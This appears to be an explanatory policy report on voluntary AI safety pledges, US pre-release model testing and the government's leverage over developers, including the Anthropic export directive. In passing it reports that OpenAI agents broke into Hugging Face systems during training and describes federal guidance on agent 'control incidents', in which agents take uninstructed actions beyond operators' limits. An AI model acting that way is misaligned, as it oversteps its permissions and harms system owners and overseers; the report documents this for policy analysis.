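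The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) said that companies have "a duty to make sure their products are safe before introducing them". In the first of eight commitments, the companies agreed to carry out "internal and external red-teaming", or deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. The external testing would involve "independent domain experts" chosen by the company. Governments had a role only in the second commitment, in which the companies agreed to "work toward" sharing information with them about dangerous capabilities. A company could therefore keep the whole pledge without giving government testers access to an unreleased model.

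The commitments were also narrow in scope. Where they mentioned particular models, they applied only to ones "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A new model slightly weaker than GPT-4 was not covered, however dangerous it might be in one field such as chemistry, and nobody was appointed to decide which models were covered. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

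### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The next pledge, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, was more demanding. It sets out three outcomes for companies to achieve, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies signed at first. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. Meta and xAI also signed. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's strongest developers, did not sign.

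Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris. In the framework, it would set *capability thresholds* or similar limits, meaning levels of danger at which extra protections apply, and explain what it would do if a model reached them. In the strongest sentence in any of the three pledges, the signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the limits. But each company sets its own limits, decides whether a model has reached them and judges whether its protections are good enough.

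The wording on outside testing is looser. Companies should consider results from independent evaluators and their home governments "as appropriate". They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models, so a company could meet that commitment by truthfully saying that outsiders take no part. Most of the leading signatories are American, so the reference to home governments gave Britain no particular claim on them, even though it had co-hosted the summit.

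### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the term Trump now prefers to AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the two earlier pledges, and it is unclear why they did not sign this one.

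The Accord has four layers:

1. The company runs internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the accord's text, in which companies promise to stop their models from hacking, or from getting into computer systems "in unintended ways". This promise addresses the sort of behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in. The accord also goes further than the promises of 2023 by mentioning training, which matters because a model can do damage inside the company before anyone considers releasing it.

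Companies again control the outside scrutiny. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that the Accord creates no penalties or certification process and that no federal agency supervises compliance. The Accord also does not name the auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common testing method. Each signatory can hire its own auditor and agree with it on what to examine, and a company unhappy with a strict auditor could presumably look for a more lenient one. The four layers include no promise of government access, but CAISI's separate agreements allow evaluations before public release, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

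The Accord at first had no deadlines, but officials announced some after meeting the signatories on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They said only that they "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the same January date. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors would presumably use to judge the controls. None of the deadlines had passed by early December, so nobody can yet say whether the companies have kept the Accord.

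| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7, later 16 | 16, later more | 6 |
| Notable absences | xAI, all Chinese developers | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Microsoft, Amazon, all Chinese developers |
| Government access before release | Not promised | Home governments' tests considered "as appropriate" | Not promised |
| Who picks the outside tester | The company | The company | The company |
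| Hardest promise | Outside red-teaming of the most powerful new models | Stop if risks exceed the company's own limits | External audit, with problems fixed |

### Who had given Britain access by April 2024?

The older promises, from Sunak's speech and the Bletchley summit, were the first to be tested publicly. In late April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading laboratories had not given the UK institute access to their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) summarised the finding as three out of four major developers not providing this access. According to Politico, only Google DeepMind had allowed something close to it.

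The companies that answered described problems with the testing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy a different tester in every country, and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. The two sides could work out the logistical problems Clark raised, but practice would not have resolved Clegg's objection, which was about jurisdiction.

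It is harder to say whether anyone had broken a promise. The Bletchley statement and the companies' earlier pledge to Sunak were so loosely worded that, on a strict reading, the companies had kept their word. But Sunak had told the public that governments and companies would test new models before release, and by that standard most of the companies had not. The British government said the new agreements made in Seoul "speak for themselves" when Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments were enough.

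Access then improved quickly. In June 2024, less than two months after the Politico report, Anthropic announced that it had given the UK institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The joint British and American tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models followed later that year. Practical difficulty was therefore at least part of the reason for the limited access in April. Bad publicity may also have encouraged the improvement, since the report appeared less than a month before the Seoul summit.

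### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. A Google manager told TechCrunch that the company regarded the release as "experimental" and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card about three weeks after the release and a fuller report at the end of April.

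In August 2025, 60 members of the UK Parliament from several parties signed an open letter accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, organised the letter. The signatories argued that releasing a model without details of its safety testing set a dangerous precedent. They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, and to say which outside bodies had tested it and when.

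Google replied in a statement to TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It said that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous safety checks, some of them by UK AISI. But TIME also reported that Google had shared Gemini 2.5 with the institute only after releasing it in March.

That timing is the most important fact in the dispute, though it does not prove a breach. The Seoul text requires companies to assess risks before they deploy a model, and Google says it did so internally. The text does not require them to give a foreign government's testers access before release, or to publish the results by a set date. The parliamentarians' complaint is strongest on transparency, because members of the public were already using the model while the evidence on its safety was private. Calling that release "experimental" would make little difference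 to someone harmed by it, and if a company may decide for itself when deployment begins, it also decides when every duty tied to deployment begins.

The episode also suggests that developers who have given access before may not keep giving it. In April 2024, Politico named Google DeepMind as the most cooperative laboratory. Eleven months later, the company released its flagship model before the UK institute had seen it.

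### Grading companies against their pledges

A single dispute may be unrepresentative, so researchers have also tried to score companies systematically. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023 to score all 16 signatories on their public disclosures. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%.

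Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. A zero in this study means a lack of public evidence. A company might guard its weights well but not describe how, since the details would help a thief. Some of the 16 also buy or adapt other companies' models more than they train their own, so a promise written for frontier developers is less relevant to them. Wang and colleagues concluded that companies should disclose how they meet their public commitments, in a form that others can verify.

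The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. It collects public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts uses them to assign letter grades. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five, including xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, were in the D range. No company scored above a D on its plans for controlling systems more capable than people.

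These grades and the 53% measure different things. The panel judges whether a company's practices are adequate, so a developer could keep every promise and still get a poor grade. DeepSeek, which signed none of the three pledges, is graded alongside companies that signed all of them. Both exercises found a wide gap between the best and worst companies, so an industry average is a poor guide to any one developer.

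The biggest gap in such scoring is confidential access. Suppose a company gives UK AISI a model four weeks before release, the institute privately reports a fault, and the company fixes it. If neither announces this, a scorer who relies on public evidence records nothing. The same scorer would probably give a higher rating to a company that publishes an excellent policy on outside testing but allows testers three days and ignores their findings. In the Gemini case, the public documents did not establish when UK AISI had received the model, and outsiders found out because a journalist asked.

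The problem is larger in the United States, where even the terms have been secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether a company has kept to them. On 9 September 2026 a coalition wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews frontier models. The coalition objected to "a confidential process" for giving the government priority access (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

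### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Scoring also misses promises that a company withdraws. In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which based the safeguards it required on what its models could do. If a model's abilities exceeded what the safeguards could handle, Anthropic would pause. The policy was a template for the frameworks that companies later promised in Seoul. It appealed to outsiders because it specified in advance a situation in which Anthropic would give up something valuable.

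A new version took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic said it would instead publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping model training while its rivals carried on would not have helped anyone. The company also argued that evaluation methods often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had shown little interest in regulating, and that one company could not meet the strictest security requirements alone.

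The argument about competition is serious because if the most careful developer stops and the others do not, the next frontier model will come from someone less careful, and the world may be no safer. But Anthropic also had strong competitors in 2023, when it made the promise. It had hoped that other developers would follow and that industry-wide rules would come next. When neither happened to the extent it wanted, the promise became harder to keep, and Anthropic changed it. The Seoul text, which Anthropic also signed, contains no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind.

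In Anthropic's favour, it announced the change openly and explained it. There is no public evidence that it had continued past the point at which the old policy required a pause. Six weeks after removing the pledge, Anthropic still showed restraint by deciding not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. It gave up less than it would have in a pause, though, because it could still supply the model to selected organisations and continue work on the next one.

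### Two readings of the record

On the generous reading, the pledges led companies and testers to work out the legal terms, technical connections and handling of secrets for pre-release testing. A law could not have done this in 2023, because these details had to be settled before testing could be made compulsory. Between April and December 2024, pre-release testing in Britain went from rare to fairly regular for at least two leading developers. By 2025 METR had counted twelve companies with a published frontier safety policy, which only a few had before Seoul. The European Union's code of practice now calls for much the same kind of document, a rule that was easier to write because companies had already tried the practice.

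Supporters of the Accord expect the same to happen again. Its text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the Accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but says it leaves questions open. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, disagreed about how much it had settled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

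On a sceptical reading, companies keep their pledges when doing so requires little sacrifice. Publishing a framework requires little, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published one before they promised to in Seoul. Even so, METR counted only twelve companies with published frameworks, fewer than the 16 original signatories, and more companies signed later. Waiting for a government's tests before a launch is a bigger sacrifice, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without waiting. Stopping development while rivals continue is the biggest, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to do that before it ever had to act on it.

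The sceptics have the better explanation of which promises hold, but it is too simple in one respect, because companies do sometimes accept large costs for safety. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra must have been expensive for OpenAI, although the company also had a commercial reason for caution, since another incident like the Hugging Face break-in would have been costly too. There is no public record, however, of a company accepting such a cost because of a pledge to a government.

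Companies of this size can easily hire an auditor by 31 December, so the Accord's first weeks will not show whether the sceptical reading is right. A harder test would come if an auditor found, shortly before a planned launch, that a company's controls did not work, and the board committee had to choose between the launch and the repair. The Accord calls for the repair but sets no deadline, and it does not require the company to disclose the auditor's findings to anyone outside.

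## How does the United States review models before release?

The United States reviews frontier models through two voluntary arrangements. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has agreements with individual developers. In August 2026 the White House added a confidential framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models the framework covers. Neither arrangement lets the government approve or block a release.

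### The agreements with five companies

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed a memorandum of understanding with it. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda established a framework for the institute to receive major new models. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, reported that the institute would have access before and after public release, and that the memoranda were not legally binding.

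A pending California bill may have encouraged OpenAI and Anthropic to sign. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) reported that the state's legislators were due to vote on the broad AI bill as soon as that week. A company can sincerely want outside testing and still prefer a voluntary agreement to a law, so the bill does not show that the companies acted in bad faith.

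On 5 May 2026, CAISI added national security testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not say which terms had changed. The renegotiation shows that a new administration can reopen these agreements without going to Congress.

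NIST said CAISI wants the results so that it can share information, encourage companies to improve their products voluntarily, and help the government understand what AI can do and how American systems compare with foreign ones. By May, some of the models CAISI had evaluated were still unreleased, though not necessarily because of a test, since developers build many versions they never intend to sell.

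Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards, and the agreements support testing in classified settings, where evaluators can ask questions that are themselves secret. For example, a weapons scientist testing whether a model can correct a flaw in a design can't type the details into a company's ordinary servers, but can do so on a classified system and judge the answer.

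Evaluators from other parts of the government can join CAISI's tests, so CAISI does not need to employ all these specialists itself. These evaluators also give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who work on AI and national security. This is sensible for a small office, but it makes CAISI dependent on agencies that have their own priorities.

### What Executive Order 14409 says

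President Trump planned to sign a stronger order on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of the text, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. He reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and technology executives. The unsigned draft asked developers to submit models 90 days ahead, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit on 2 June.

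*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out the review in its third section. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director then consults other officials and decides how capable at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask the government whether a model they are working on qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will also get early access.

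The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined. Developers cannot look up the threshold because the measurements behind it are classified. The threshold also concerns only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone design a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

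The order allows the government access to a model for "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners, who may receive it well before the public does. Mitchell and others described this less precisely, as 30 days before release. If a company plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 March and to everyone on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January, two months before the public. If the company instead released it to everyone on 1 March, with no early partners, the government would have it for at most 30 days before the public.

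Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company could offer three days and still comply with the order. Even the full period contains only about 20 to 22 working days, close to the 20-working-day minimum for most evaluations under the European Union's code. UK AISI's full three-tier testing could take longer.

The order is vague about who does the testing. It provides for access by "the Federal Government" and never mentions CAISI. The Commerce Department, through NIST's director, is only one of the offices that the lead agencies must consult. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House that summer over who would review the most powerful models. The NSA ended up with the clearest formal authority.

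| | CAISI's agreements | Framework under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2024; renegotiated by May 2026 | August 2026 |
| Models | Those that the five companies supply | Those above a classified cyber threshold |
| Main risks | Cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber |
| Lead | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | NSA director decides which models count; no single tester named |
| Time for testing | No public minimum | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
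| Public terms | Announcements only | The order, but not the framework |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

The order gives the government few ways to act on an unfavourable result. The government may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" and help choose the trusted partners. The order also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, and creates a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. These provisions are mainly designed to give defenders a head start. A bank that can search its own software with a new model for a month may fix the flaws before criminals get the same model. This head start helps the bank even if nobody delays the release, but it does not protect against a model that is dangerous because it ignores its instructions.

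The order states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This wording does not ban licensing. Congress could still create a licence, and another clause preserves any powers agencies already have under other laws. The order requires appropriate protection for developers' secrets, but it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a company whose secrets leaked would have to sue under some other law.

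### The framework that nobody published

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to finish the framework. Three days before the deadline, it was still unsettled exactly how the review process would work, what "frontier model" meant and whether the scheme was truly voluntary, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026).

On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline". The White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, government staff went through it with the industry. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies present. Three people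 familiar with the discussions told Axios that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). CBS News found the framework still unpublished on 10 September.

The secrecy makes Hess's last question hard to answer. The order is legally voluntary, but a developer that wants government contracts, or a say over which partners get its model first, may feel it can't refuse. Outsiders can't judge how strong that pressure is without knowing what the framework offers participating companies and whether it treats others differently.

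Meta's position is an example of how little is public. In 2024 Nick Clegg said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute, but it is not among the five companies whose agreements CAISI has announced. In August 2026 Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia joined the talks on the new framework, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but the White House announced no agreements afterwards. *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, lists Meta among the participants. Meta signed the White House Accord in September.

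Meta has moved closer to the government's process, but it is not publicly known to have promised testers access to any particular model. Early testing of Meta's models would be especially useful because the company has released several with open weights.

### Security without licensing

Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, defended the order to the New York Times as a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry to balance innovation and security", in a remark that IAPP quoted. The order's opening section similarly credits American leadership in AI partly to the government's refusal to burden the industry with regulation, and says new national security concerns call for coordinated action with companies. On this view, licensing would slow American developers, while cooperation gives the government much of the same information sooner.

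The early record partly supports the administration's voluntary approach. Five leading developers agreed to testing without a law, and several more companies came to the August talks. A voluntary scheme can also start quickly, whereas a licensing law could take years to pass and survive court challenges. But a voluntary scheme has the least effect on developers who don't want to cooperate, and their models may be the ones that most need testing.

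Developers had reasons to prefer the final order, which gives them a shorter review with no licence. The reported calls from industry leaders came before Trump dropped the earlier version, but nobody has shown that they caused the changes. Weaker testing does not always serve developers' interests, however. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. A company that expects the government to test its models has good reason to want a competent tester that finishes on time.

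Some critics think any voluntary scheme is too weak. California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* quotes two of them. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, said that AI companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily". Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted Congress to act, welcomed Trump's admission that AI poses a real threat but wrote that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans".

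The coalition that wrote to Trump in September instead called for the framework to be published, whether or not taking part was compulsory. Secrecy favours the large firms that have already read the document. They can plan a launch around the review, prepare the right records and perhaps influence the next version. A start-up about to build its first frontier model has to guess what the government will ask for, and university researchers can't point out mistakes in a procedure they have never seen. The AI Now Institute adds that, judging by what has leaked, the framework seems to leave out many of the core concerns about AI safety.

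The usual security reasons for secrecy apply to the classified tests, but they do not explain why the procedure must also be secret. The government could publish how long a review lasts, which agency runs it, what a developer must supply and what happens after a bad result without revealing any test questions. Withholding the procedure does not hide it from the participating companies, which are best placed to game the test and already know how the review works.

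### What Washington has issued since October

On 29 September Trump ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI soon became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists voluntary agreements with developers among the centre's duties, but describes it as leading *unclassified* evaluations. That fits with the NSA controlling the classified cyber tests. The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This duty is awkward because other governments may want to trust the centre's test results.

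Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Its stated task is to coordinate federal work so that America continues to lead in AI. It must also report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), which would be about 1 February 2027.

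The Force has no announced power over releases, and its relation to the testing framework is unclear. Neither the NSA's director nor the commerce secretary is among its named leaders. CNA reported that members of the administration's AI task force met the Accord's signatories on 3 December and repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. Testing should inform technical judgements like this one, but the meeting led to no announced change in pre-release review.

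On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published the most detailed public document of the autumn, which deals with accidents during development. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's explicit or implied limits. The definition excludes cases where an attacker tricks the agent with hidden instructions, because the agencies count the agent's actions as instructed.

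The agencies advise developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their security. They say a developer should be able to cut off an agent quickly, and should start or resume a training run only after a structured risk assessment has satisfied its leadership. This advice is no more binding than the June order, but it applies during training, which the order barely covers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during training and testing, so a review in the last month before a release could have come too late to prevent the break-in.

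On 24 November the centre also asked for public comment on a draft about measuring *uplift*, the extra help a model gives someone compared with the tools they already have. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) shows that at least some of its work on methods is still public.

### An office without a statute

CAISI appears to have no statute of its own. Successive administrations created and renamed it by announcement alone. Congress can cut off its funding, but a commerce secretary could give the centre new duties, or move its duties elsewhere, without a vote. Political support has offered some protection. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* includes a statement that called the survival of the centre's core mission in 2025 a sign of bipartisan support. The centre has lasted through two administrations and three names, but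 the June order left it out, which would have been harder to do if its testing duties had been written into law.

Its leadership has been less stable. The Associated Press reported that the administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, was director when CAISI announced the May agreements, but he resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was doing the job as well as his own.

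The agreements can outlast a director because the companies made them with the centre. Frequent changes of director still do damage, because an acting director who also runs another agency has less time to persuade a company to hand over a model earlier or to insist on a second test after a repair. The post was also vacant while other officials were finishing the framework, which was when the centre most needed a strong advocate.

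Funding is another weakness. The Associated Press reported that the centre was allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, although the United States has far more frontier developers.

The centre has published less as well. In June, Gizmodo relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order. In August, Congress began asking about the missing reports. NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June, so the pause either began after that assessment or allowed reports on foreign models.

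Control has shifted towards the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the centre around April. Three of the centre's senior staff would now move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the change to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

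Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to please the industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. The centre already took its directives from a member of Trump's cabinet, so it was never fully independent, but the move leaves fewer people between its test results and the officials who want American companies to win. Those officials would now be the first to see a finding that embarrassed a leading developer, and no known rule requires them to publish it.

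## What can a government do if a developer refuses?

Neither American testing arrangement carries a penalty for refusing, so a developer can turn down a test and release its model anyway. A government that objects can criticise the company in public, stop buying from it or sue it over a misleading promise. It can also use a trade or emergency power written for another purpose, or enforce a law written for AI. A government can use these tools to punish a company, and some of them to take a model off the market, but few give testers access to the model before its public release.

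### Publicity and broken promises

A government can publicize a refusal at almost no expense. Publicity may have helped Britain get better access in 2024, but in the 2025 dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google simply denied breaking its promise. Publicity works only if outsiders learn of the refusal, and a government tester that reveals one may lose access to the next model.

Consumer-protection law could help enforce some promises. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, which might include a developer that advertised outside testing and then skipped it. The FTC's dispute with Facebook shows how slow enforcement can be. In 2012 the FTC finalised a settlement over charges that Facebook had told users they could keep information private and then shared it. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so it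 obtained an order. A $5 billion penalty followed in 2019, after the FTC concluded that Facebook had violated that order.

A safety pledge would be harder to enforce than a promise about privacy. The FTC would need a statement specific enough to be false and important enough to affect customers' choices, and phrases like "as appropriate" leave a company wide discretion. A company can also openly withdraw a promise before breaking it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. A company that never promised access does not deceive anyone by refusing it.

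### Government purchasing

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best recent example of a government using its purchasing power, although it concerned military use of a model, not testing. Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the Pentagon demanded terms that allowed "all lawful use". Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and on 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally found that its products were a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered their removal from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

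The government relied on two statutes to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on the first, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the judge found the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation".

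On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second statute covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, regardless of the company's motive. Judge Henderson, dissenting, warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces restrictions the government dislikes. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reasoning could apply to all of them.

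Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Until the company wins, federal contractors that rely on its models face legal risk and disruption (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

A purchasing ban may not secure access, because a developer with enough other customers can accept the loss. The appeals court noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. A smaller company that depended on defence work might have given in. A government could also require testing in its contracts from the start, which would be less disruptive than a ban and easier to defend in court. The company could still sell an untested model to everyone else.

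### The export directive of June 2026

The US government has once used export controls to take a frontier model off the market. These controls require a licence to send sensitive goods or technology abroad or to share them with a foreigner in the US. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

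Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers to block requests for help with hacking.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

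Ten days after Executive Order 14409, which created no licensing requirement, the Commerce Department imposed one on a single company under a different law.

#### The legal basis

The letter gave two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis in Mondaq, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets officials require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick called this risk unacceptable, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

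Both grounds are open to dispute. A customer who uses Fable 5 over the internet sends questions to Anthropic's servers and receives answers, but never obtains the model. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had taken the view that this kind of remote software use was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law may not cover it. The military-intelligence rule concerns only particular countries, whereas Lutnick's letter applied to every foreigner, including a Canadian programmer in Toronto.

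Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* why export controls are hard to apply to hosted models. The controls assume that a controlled item moves between jurisdictions, but a hosted model stays on American servers while people abroad use its abilities.

No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a software company with developers in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, calling the harm to its business "existential" (NDTV, *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*). It dropped the case in July after the government lifted the controls (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). A future administration could therefore try the same approach, and another developer could still defeat it in court.

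#### The evidence

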